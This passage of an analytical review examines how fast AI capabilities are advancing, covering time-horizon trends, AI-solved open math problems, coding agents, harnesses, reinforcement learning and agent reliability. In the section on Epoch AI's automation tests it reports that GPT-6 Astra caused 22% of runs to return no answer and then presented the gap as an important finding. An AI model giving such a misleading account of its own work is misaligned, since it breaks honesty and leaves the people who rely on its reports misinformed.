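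Doubling times are a poor guide to how quickly tasks become automated. The job tasks have the shortest doubling time in the table but by far the slowest rise in success. When a task's length hardly affects success, a tiny improvement is enough to reach the same success rate on tasks twice as long. Mertens and colleagues make this point and prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

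It is harder to explain why length matters so much less in the job survey. Mertens and colleagues considered three technical explanations. METR's set includes tasks that take seconds, but leaving out the shortest ones only changed its slope from −1.08 to −0.99 per tenfold increase in length. Workers' estimates of task length are imprecise, but a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the difference. Combining many models could flatten the curve, but the curves for individual models were mostly flat too. The researchers think the kind of work is the more likely reason. Many of METR's tasks have a definite right answer and one mistake can ruin the result, whereas a training plan or a letter to a client can still be acceptable with a weak paragraph.

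The design of the survey probably contributed as well. It turned both three-day jobs and half-hour jobs into 150-word scenarios with answers of at most 700 words. The model did not have to find the relevant files, keep track of earlier decisions or talk to colleagues, which take up much of the time in long jobs. Mertens and colleagues note that most answers fell well short of the word limit, and that a limit should have hurt the longer tasks and made the curve steeper. It would have that effect if raters expected three days' worth of work from a three-day job, but it would hide the difficulty of long tasks if they judged answers by what could reasonably fit on two pages.

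Random errors in the ratings would flatten the curve further. If a fifth of the ratings were no better than coin flips, a true rise from 10% to 90% would appear as a rise from 18% to 82%. That would slow the measured progress by about a third, far too little to explain the whole gap.

The eleven-year estimate also cannot describe how models reached their present level. Extended backwards, the trend implies that AI systems could already do 10% of the hour-and-a-half tasks in early 2018, a few months before OpenAI released its first GPT model. No language model of that time could follow written instructions of this kind. The fitted curve is already at about 50% in mid-2023, when the survey's oldest models came out, so success must have risen much faster at some point before then. That faster rise may have been a wave passing through office work before the period the survey covers.

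Real projects at AI companies may lie between these two sets of tasks. Naam reports that between June and October 2026, the length of research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than in extrapolations of METR's chart. If so, the three-year figure applies to well-specified software tasks and is too short even for much of the work in software companies.

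### Thirty-two open problems in six months

Mathematics has produced the most striking candidate for a sudden ability. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record was four in a year, so the new rate was 16 times the previous best. On 20 November, the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, also resolved the Riemann hypothesis.

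The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* traces the wave of AI solutions in mathematics to May 2026, when OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. The largest batch of results came in October. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and released papers on 372 of them. OpenAI listed 63% of those 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems attempted.

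A list of open problems excludes everything mathematicians have been able to solve, so it begins roughly where their ability ends. An AI system can improve for years without solving any problem on the list, and then become able to solve many of them at about the same time. A numerical example can use the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a slope of 0.2, and 100 hypothetical problems with difficulties spread evenly between 170 and 210.

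| Ability of the best model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 150 | 0 |
| 160 | 2 |
| 170 | 9 |
| 180 | 27 |
| 190 | 50 |

Ability rises steadily, by 10 points in every row, but the count barely changes at first and then grows by about 20 problems per row.

But the number of problems solved in this example still rises too slowly to match what happened. At 14 points a year, the recent trend for reasoning models, the model would solve at most 17 problems in any six months. It could reach 32 only if the problems were closer together in difficulty, ability rose faster, or something else added to the count.

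Search effort may well explain why some solutions appeared suddenly. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result took about three hours of computation by the top model on an ordinary ChatGPT subscription, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. At that price a company can try thousands of problems in a few weeks, which no group of mathematicians could do. Slightly older models could probably have solved some of those problems, but nobody had tried them. In those cases the new model's release date determined when the solutions appeared, much as the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic made years of gains in aircraft speed visible at once.

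Attention had affected such counts before. Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collected on a website. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but some of these changes only updated the website to reflect solutions found years earlier. Solutions also led to further solutions. Within a week of the unit distance result, human researchers had adapted its method to disprove another major conjecture.

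Search effort explains the famous cases less well. In October OpenAI's model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in the outer quarter of the strip where mathematicians could not previously rule them out. Mathematicians had not neglected this problem. OpenAI said the proof did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing. Counterexamples made up only 21% of the October results, so the wave was not mainly a matter of finding lucky ones. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples were a slightly smaller share of AI results than of human results over the past decade.

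A repeated test with the same rules shows the underlying pace better. First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, gives AI systems ten research problems that have unpublished human solutions of at most 12 pages, and expert reviewers grade the answers. In October GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of the 10, compared with 5 for OpenAI's entry in the previous round. ProofCouncil, a harness built around OpenAI's model, went from 7 to 9. A gain of two problems is substantial, but it doesn't look like the arrival of a new ability. It could also easily be chance, because the test is small and the problems change each round.

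Results from the same round also suggest that the threshold is steep. A system built on Kimi K3, the open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved none of the ten problems, although Epoch AI had measured open models as only about four months behind on general benchmarks. First Proof concludes that the gap is much wider in research mathematics. Research problems may instead magnify a modest difference in ability, because one serious error makes a whole proof fail. It is hard to tell which explanation is right from ten problems, since a system with a true success rate of up to about a quarter could plausibly score zero.

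On balance, the count of 32 is better evidence of a threshold effect, amplified by a burst of searching, than of a jump in capability. A real acceleration may also have contributed, since the strongest results came from unreleased models that the public index does not cover, and progress on OpenAI's own measure of pretraining sped up in the same year. Someone could settle the question by giving the same 4,000 problems and the same computing budget to each of OpenAI's models from the past two years. If the older models solved 1%, 2% and 4%, the ability had been improving for some time. If they solved none, the case for a jump would be much stronger.

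### When coding agents became worth using

Programmers' opinion of coding agents changed almost as quickly. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, agents were sometimes useful but needed close supervision. Nine months later, after Opus 4.5, many experienced programmers were handing over whole tasks and writing little code themselves. METR's measurements show no comparable jump between the two models. The 50% horizon rose from 59 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes, or 2.3 doublings in nine months, which is close to the trend since 2023.

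Steady gains in ability can cause a sudden change of habit because the decision to delegate has a break-even point. Suppose a programmer needs an hour for a task, or 30 minutes to brief an agent and check its work. If the agent fails, the programmer has to do the task anyway. The expected time with the agent is 30 + 60(1 − p) minutes, where p is its chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about half of one-hour tasks, so delegating took an hour on average and saved nothing. With Opus 4.5's horizon and slope, p is 72% and the expected time is 47 minutes. That rise of 22 percentage points saves about a fifth of the hour, so a programmer who never delegated these tasks before should now delegate all of them.

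Programmers have different break-even points, because some code is easier to check and some mistakes do more harm. The profession as a whole should therefore take months to switch, even though each person may switch in a week. Quicker checking has the same effect as a better model. If checking and briefing took 15 minutes instead of 30, an agent that succeeded only a quarter of the time would break even.

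Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, fits a jump in capability somewhat better. By then METR had raised its estimate for Opus 4.5 to 5 hours 20 minutes, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. A horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 therefore meant a doubling in about two months, roughly twice as fast as the trend since 2023. But the interval around the 12-hour estimate is wide and extends down to the figure for Opus 4.5. Cotra still took the result as a sign that her forecast of a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026 was much too low.

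Programmers who knew how long it took to check an agent's work could have worked out the success rate they needed, then used METR's trend to estimate roughly when agents would reach that threshold. Mathematicians had much less evidence for such a forecast, because nobody can reliably measure how hard a problem is until someone has solved it.

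## How much more an existing model can be made to do

Faster checking can make a coding agent worth using even if its model doesn't change. Researchers have measured many such improvements by keeping a trained model fixed, or nearly fixed, and changing its instructions, its tools or the compute it uses for each answer. Some gains matched those from years of growth in training compute, but nearly all depended on a model that already succeeded some of the time.

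### Gains measured in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic estimate in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They searched published results, rather than running experiments, for cases in which a smaller model with some improvement beat a larger model without it. In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem, and a second copy, trained to recognise correct solutions, picked one. Together they beat a model with 175 billion parameters. The larger model had needed about 26 times as much training compute, so the compute-equivalent gain was more than 26.

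| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Computing per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | Up to 10 times as much |
| Showing it a few solved examples | About 2 to over 26 | 5 to 50 times |
| Training it briefly to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | None to over 20 | Unchanged |
| A harness that searches through possible programs and tests them | Over 10 | About 80 times |
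| Picking from 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 | 200 times |

A fivefold gain equals a little over a year of growth in training compute at the recent pace, and a 26-fold gain equals more than two years. Any extra training typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

However, the gains were narrow. The model with tools became much better at arithmetic and factual questions but no better at translation, although one of its tools was a translator. Researchers who introduce a technique may also choose benchmarks on which it does well. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning in more recent models, and they could not say how much the techniques would help when combined. Developers have since trained several of these techniques into models, so telling a reasoning model to work step by step adds little.

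### Three tries and a checker

Suppose a model succeeds at a task 60% of the time, and each attempt is independent. It tries up to three times and submits the first answer that passes a check. With a perfect checker, it fails only if all three attempts fail, so it succeeds 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% of the time.

Now suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also a tenth of the wrong ones. Each attempt has a 60% chance of producing an accepted right answer, a 4% chance of an accepted wrong one and a 36% chance of a rejection. With up to three attempts, 0.6 × (1 + 0.36 + 0.36²) = 89.4% of tasks end with a right answer, 6.0% end with an accepted wrong answer and 4.7% end with no answer. The same calculation gives very different results for weaker models.

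| Success per attempt | Perfect checker, three tries: right | Flawed checker, three tries: right | Flawed checker, three tries: wrong | Flawed checker, unlimited tries: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 93.6% | 89.4% | 6.0% | 93.8% |
| 10% | 27.1% | 24.7% | 22.2% | 52.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 27.0% | 1.0% |

Retrying and checking answers can make a model dependable on tasks it already solves occasionally, but it does much less for tasks the model almost never solves. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts gains almost nothing from three tries. With a perfect checker it could reach a 95% chance of success, but only after about 3,000 attempts. With the flawed checker, 99% of the answers it submitted would be wrong, however long it kept trying.

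*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found a limit to what repeated attempts can achieve on two programming benchmarks with incomplete tests. Weaker models wrote more wrong programs that passed the tests, so no number of attempts let them match a sufficiently strong model's first try. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below 10. Choosing the most common answer can't replace a checker on hard problems. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 answers to each problem in a mathematics set. Correct answers were rare on many of the problems, so the most common answer was often wrong.

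The gain from retrying also depends on whether attempts are independent. If a model averages 60% because it always solves six tasks in ten and never solves the other four, it still solves only 60% with three tries at each task. METR's software tasks are closer to this case than to independent attempts.

### One model in several harnesses

Changing a model's harness can more than double its score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects several of the largest reported effects, which come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, and a smaller version of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness designed for coding and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12% respectively.

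Large score differences between harnesses may be due more to a bad harness than to what a good one can add. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. They also point out that most comparisons run each combination of model and harness only once, although scores from ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified can differ by up to 6 points.

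Liu and Han therefore ran seven models in three widely used harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. One harness gave the model a single command-line tool and about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. Another, Anthropic's Claude Code, sent 16,600 tokens with every step. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses typically changed 13% of outcomes, as did rerunning the same harness, while switching models changed 26%. On a larger set of about 445 tasks, the single-tool harness and Claude Code differed by only 0.2 points on average across four models.

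Some pairings of model and harness did affect scores. The third harness, OpenCode, scored 8 to 9 points lower than the others with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not let the model continue answers that reached a length limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than the minimal harness on the hardest tasks but had no such lead on the larger set. Costs also varied. For one model, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in the number solved.

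Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code, and it came within one task of its usual score on the 45 hardest tasks. They also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness, in which a fixed model's score did not improve significantly while its token use nearly doubled. These studies come close to following one unchanged model while the engineering around it matures, and on these tasks the engineering added almost nothing. The 45-task comparison could have missed a small benefit, since it would detect even a 13-point difference only about half the time.

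Harnesses seem to matter more in office work. *OfficePrism* (2026) ran ten models in five harnesses with two sets of tools, and the gap between the best and worst harness for the same model was 8.6 points at the median and 15.4 at most. Part of that gap is chance, because five noisy scores would differ even if the harnesses were equally good. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score on a customer-service test by as much as 27 points. But the test had only 15 tasks, so 27 points is four tasks, and random variation between runs was about half as large.

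Better models may depend less on the harness. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), published scores for GPT-4o ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% across harnesses, while those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Within one harness, moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4 added 24 points. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers ten models and seven harnesses, stronger models varied less across harnesses in how often they earned at least 80% of the marks on a task, but not in how often they earned full marks.

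### More computing for each answer

A fixed model can also spend longer on a problem. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared several ways for Claude Sonnet 4 to use the same number of tokens on 15 hard programming tasks. With 1,000 tokens, the model did best by writing several independent programs and choosing one, which solved 80% of the tasks. With 5,000 tokens, this method did no better, one long chain of reasoning solved 73%, and revising a program in response to feedback solved 93%. Revision solved at least 97.8% with 20,000 tokens. Feedback from a failed program gives the model information that another fresh attempt would not.

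Extra reasoning without feedback can make a model less accurate. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), two models with 32 billion parameters did best on competition mathematics with about 12,000 tokens of reasoning, and their accuracy fell with more.

Agents with feedback also reach limits. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents worked on improving other models. On a benchmark of school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder tasks, the agents kept refining their initial strategy when they needed a different one. A weaker model may not catch up even if it uses more tokens. On the circuit-design tasks of *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million.

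### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Reasoning models are hard to classify as either new capability or better engineering. Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters, but it might only make the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. In that case, much of the faster progress since 2024 came from a maturing technique. If reinforcement learning instead adds abilities the model lacked, reasoning models are a new capability.

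Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. They gave each model many attempts at a problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, so a rare ability would show up even in a model that usually failed. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points after 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised first-attempt success from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

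The base models could have guessed some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. For 24 of 25 school mathematics problems, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. They concluded that reinforcement learning made existing abilities more dependable but lost a few of them. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, did increase the number of problems solved over many attempts.

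Critics replied that both the measure and the training were inadequate. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposed counting an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct, and found that reinforcement learning did encourage correct reasoning. NVIDIA researchers trained a small model for much longer in a project called ProRL. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that ProRL produced lasting gains in what the model could solve on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems, but that the gains levelled off on others.

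In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) then showed that many of the reported reversals could be due to chance. Of nine publicly available trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, only one passed a test for a real reversal, and only narrowly. Limits on answer length also distorted the comparison, because base models ran out of space more often. Yang repeated the test on 1,060 new competition problems with a generous length limit.

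| Trained model | Lead over base model, one attempt (points) | Lead over base model, 128 attempts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | +3.7 | −0.1 |
| AceReason, 7 billion | +5.3 | +0.8 |

Of the four models, only the two smaller ones got worse by more than chance would explain. Hard problems became easier on average, and all of the loss came from 2% to 3% of the problems, on which the trained model settled on one wrong answer and kept repeating it. Training had very different effects on two problems that the base model had each solved in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

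Such losses hardly affect first-attempt scores, but they can greatly reduce the chance of success over many attempts. If a model's success rate on a problem falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 2.5%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts and checkers are most useful on rarely solved problems. Reinforcement learning can therefore reduce the gain from adding a harness.

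### Where training has nothing to reward

Reinforcement learning has the same problem as repeated tries. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) explains that if every attempt at a training problem fails, the model gets almost no signal about what to change. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a batch of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing a success, while a batch of 512 has a 40% chance. The ProRL model had stopped improving after about 3,000 training steps, but it began to improve again when Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, raised the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512.

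Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic puzzles, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. The models first learned puzzles with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning then improved their first attempts at such puzzles but not the share they solved within 128 attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. Training on puzzles with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, raised the share solved within 128 attempts, even on puzzles with up to 20 operations. The gains disappeared when the training puzzles were too far beyond the models' range.

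Knowing each step may not be enough for a model to learn to combine them. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found that models that could reliably carry out every step still failed to learn a combination if complete solutions never appeared during training. After a modest amount of instruction in combining the steps, the models could learn the rest through reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used guidance from a teacher in a similar way, and raised scores both with one attempt and with 256 attempts.

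There is some evidence that reinforcement learning gives tool-using agents new abilities. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a model 64 attempts at each of 300 problems. It solved 243 before reinforcement learning and 251 afterwards. Among the 200 questions that required searching for information, the trained model solved 10 that it had failed before and failed 2 that it had solved. On pure mathematics, it gained 3 and lost 3. These numbers are small, and failing 64 times does not prove inability, since a model with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 would fail all 64 attempts 94% of the time.

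No number of failures can prove that a model lacks an ability, because, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random text would eventually contain a correct answer. Underlying capability therefore has to mean succeeding often enough that someone could find a correct answer in a practical number of attempts. By that standard, training that raises a success rate from one in four to nine in ten makes an existing ability dependable, while an increase from one in a million to one in ten adds a new one.

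On long tasks, making a model more reliable at steps it can already do can let it complete tasks it almost never could before. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes a 20-step task about once in 1,250 attempts. If training raises that rate to 98%, the model completes the task two times in three. Epoch AI likewise argues that more reinforcement learning lets a model do some tasks that it could not do before with any amount of computing per answer.

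Reasoning models therefore look like a maturing technique on short problems and, for practical purposes, a new capability on long ones. Most of the evidence comes from models that are far smaller than those leading companies sell and were trained with much less reinforcement learning.

### The falling price of a fixed result

Cheaper computing makes all these methods more practical. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. They attributed about 3-fold a year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and economic forces such as competition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the algorithmic part at 3.22-fold on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, with a wide 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75, and the hardware part at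 only about 1.3-fold.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The fastest falls had all occurred within the previous year, so they were the least likely to last. Prices per token fall much more slowly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that they halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models, which is a 1.9-fold and a 1.6-fold fall a year, respectively. The models in each price range also improve, so customers pay less for each token and get more from it.

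Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. Part of the progress on benchmarks has therefore come from spending more on each answer.

### If nobody trained a stronger model

Gains from better harnesses would probably run out first in work such as software repair, where a year of releases made almost no difference. They would last longer in fields where nobody has yet connected models properly to the files and tools they need. But those gains would be large only because the starting point was poor, as with the speed-up of the wasteful Python program.

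Better checkers could get more correct answers from the same model. In the three-try example, if the checker accepted 1% of wrong answers instead of 10%, correct results would rise from 89.4% to 93.2% and undetected errors would fall from 6.0% to 0.6%. Software tests and formal proofs make such checkers possible, but much professional work has no equivalent.

Developers could also continue reinforcement learning on their existing pretrained models. In experiments by Yue and colleagues, the trained models' first-attempt scores were more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts. Closing that gap would make the models much more dependable without any progress in pretraining, though by most measures they would also count as stronger.

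How long prices kept falling would depend on whether developers stopped training altogether. Much of the past fall came from new, smaller models that matched older, larger ones, and developers could keep making such models for some time even if the best score never rose. If all training stopped, hardware would still get cheaper, and engineers could still find faster ways to run the existing models. At the task where a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a user who can afford three attempts today would need 3,000 for a 95% chance of success. That many would become affordable in about four years if prices fell 5-fold a year, but in 26 years if they fell only as fast as hardware costs. Even then, the user would need a nearly perfect checker to find the right answer among thousands of wrong ones.

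## Reliability and usefulness in deployed systems

Developers kept training stronger models throughout 2026, and benchmark scores kept rising. People who use AI at work also need to know whether an agent that did a job correctly today will do so again tomorrow. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. The paper's own measurements, and several records of real work, suggest that reliability has improved more slowly than benchmark scores.

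### What an average leaves out

Suppose a company tries two agents on the same ten tasks.

| Tasks | Old agent's chance of success | New agent's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 easy ones | 100% | 100% |
| 4 harder ones | 0% | 50% |
| 2 hardest ones | 0% | 0% |

Average accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, but the new agent can be trusted with only the same four tasks as the old one. An employee who checks every result benefits from the new agent, but a company that lets it issue refunds unsupervised may be worse off, because the company knew which requests the old agent would get wrong.

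Rabanser and colleagues measure this with outcome consistency, the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task it solves half the time scores 0. The old agent's consistency is 1 and the new one's is 0.6. An agent can therefore become less consistent as it improves, because it starts to solve many tasks occasionally before it can solve them every time.

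Consistency is one of four dimensions in the study, which borrows them from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Robustness is the share of normal accuracy an agent keeps when something changes, such as the wording of the request or the format of a database. Predictability is how well an agent's confidence indicates when it is likely to fail. An agent that reports 70% confidence every time, and is right 70% of the time, is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user choose which answers to check. Choosing them requires discrimination, meaning that the agent reports higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. The last dimension, safety, covers how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm results.

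### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

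Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also gave it five rewordings of each instruction, made its tools fail 20% of the time and changed the format of its data. Afterwards they asked it how confident it was. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average would hide rare disasters.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Agents usually took similar kinds of action on each run, but in a different order, and often reached a different result. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to attempt a task. Calibration improved clearly, especially in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models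 were worse than their predecessors. The newest models also broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

Part of the flat trend comes from the measures themselves. Most models already scored near the maximum for coping with tool failures and changed formats, so two of the three components of robustness had little room to rise. Consistency can fall as an agent starts to solve harder tasks, as in the ten-task example. Also, with only five runs, an agent with an even chance of success on every task would score about 0.2 for consistency instead of 0, because some sets of five agree by luck.

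The low consistency may not extend to other kinds of work, since repeated attempts at METR's software tasks usually all succeed or all fail. More importantly, Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models were not much more reliable, but they used a single harness for each benchmark. Their results therefore do not show how much reliability an engineer could add with retries, checks and limits on what the agent may do.

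### Half-day tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers use agents with harnesses built for their work, so the company's records come closer to measuring models and engineering together. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures in the first two rows below. The other two rows come from fitting METR's curve through those figures, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two ranges.

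| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four hours completed unaided | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of four to eight hours completed unaided | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's recent figure of 3.6 months. Agents became much more likely to complete long tasks, but the 80% horizon, the length of task they could complete dependably, hardly changed. The 80% figures are rough because they come from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the data.

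OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the increase is not a clean measure of capability. If researchers learned which tasks suit agents, success would rise even if the model stayed the same. If they began delegating harder tasks of the same length, the figures would understate the improvement.

The kind of task affected the agents' success more than seven months of progress did. Between August and mid-October, agents at one company succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. No single number therefore describes how ready the agents were.

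In OpenAI's previous report, from September, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The Rundown AI says the report's success charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If many of those tasks failed, the true success rates were lower than the charts show.

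Researchers still valued the agents highly. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. In a survey about hypothetical trade-offs, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. An agent that fails at half of its longer tasks can be worth that much to an expert who can quickly tell which attempts failed.

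### Epoch AI's own work

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gave the best available agents tasks he had picked from his own job, and the agents failed every task (*How close is AI to taking my job*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the test to more of the organisation's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research. The graders used the checklist they would apply to an employee.

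In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but an editor would have rejected or revised all of their results. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's charts but produced a chart too cluttered to read.

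The requirements that models still fail may be the hardest ones, so a score of 65% does not mean that the models are about two-thirds of the way to doing the work alone. Even near-perfect scores would not be enough for that, because small chances of error add up over many requirements, as they do over the steps of a long task.

Epoch AI repeated the test in November with six models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they score about the same on the ECI. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points within weeks, while OpenAI's did not improve.

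The test may understate progress over time if tasks are removed once models can do them, because only tasks that models cannot do will remain. For example, Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work.

### Minutes instead of hours

Naam uses the companies' internal data to argue that forecasters have misjudged both the level and the pace of AI progress. For matching models, the 80%-success time horizons he infers from ECI scores are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The ECI score of the best model on 1 September converts to 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes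 that METR's curve gives for the company's October results.

Naam also compares these records with *AI 2027*, an influential scenario of very rapid progress, and finds that the scenario overestimated the internal horizons by a factor of more than 100. The argument bears on predictions that AI will soon take over AI research. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

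Critics have replied that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a method that cannot work, whereas METR's tasks are ones that people have completed or that experts consider feasible. Even a few impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks at every length were impossible, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With the slope METR found for Claude Opus 4.5, this would make the horizon ten times shorter. At 17.5%, the horizon would be about 33 times shorter, equal to Naam's entire gap, and at 20% or more the agent could never reach 80%.

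This reply is much weaker at 50% success, where the horizon would only halve if 17.5% of tasks were impossible. On METR's test, the latest models succeed half the time on roughly week-long tasks. The October figures imply that OpenAI's agents succeeded half the time on tasks of a little over two hours, about 18 times shorter. Impossible tasks therefore don't explain most of that gap. They also can't explain slow growth, because a fixed share of impossible tasks shortens the horizon by the same factor at every date.

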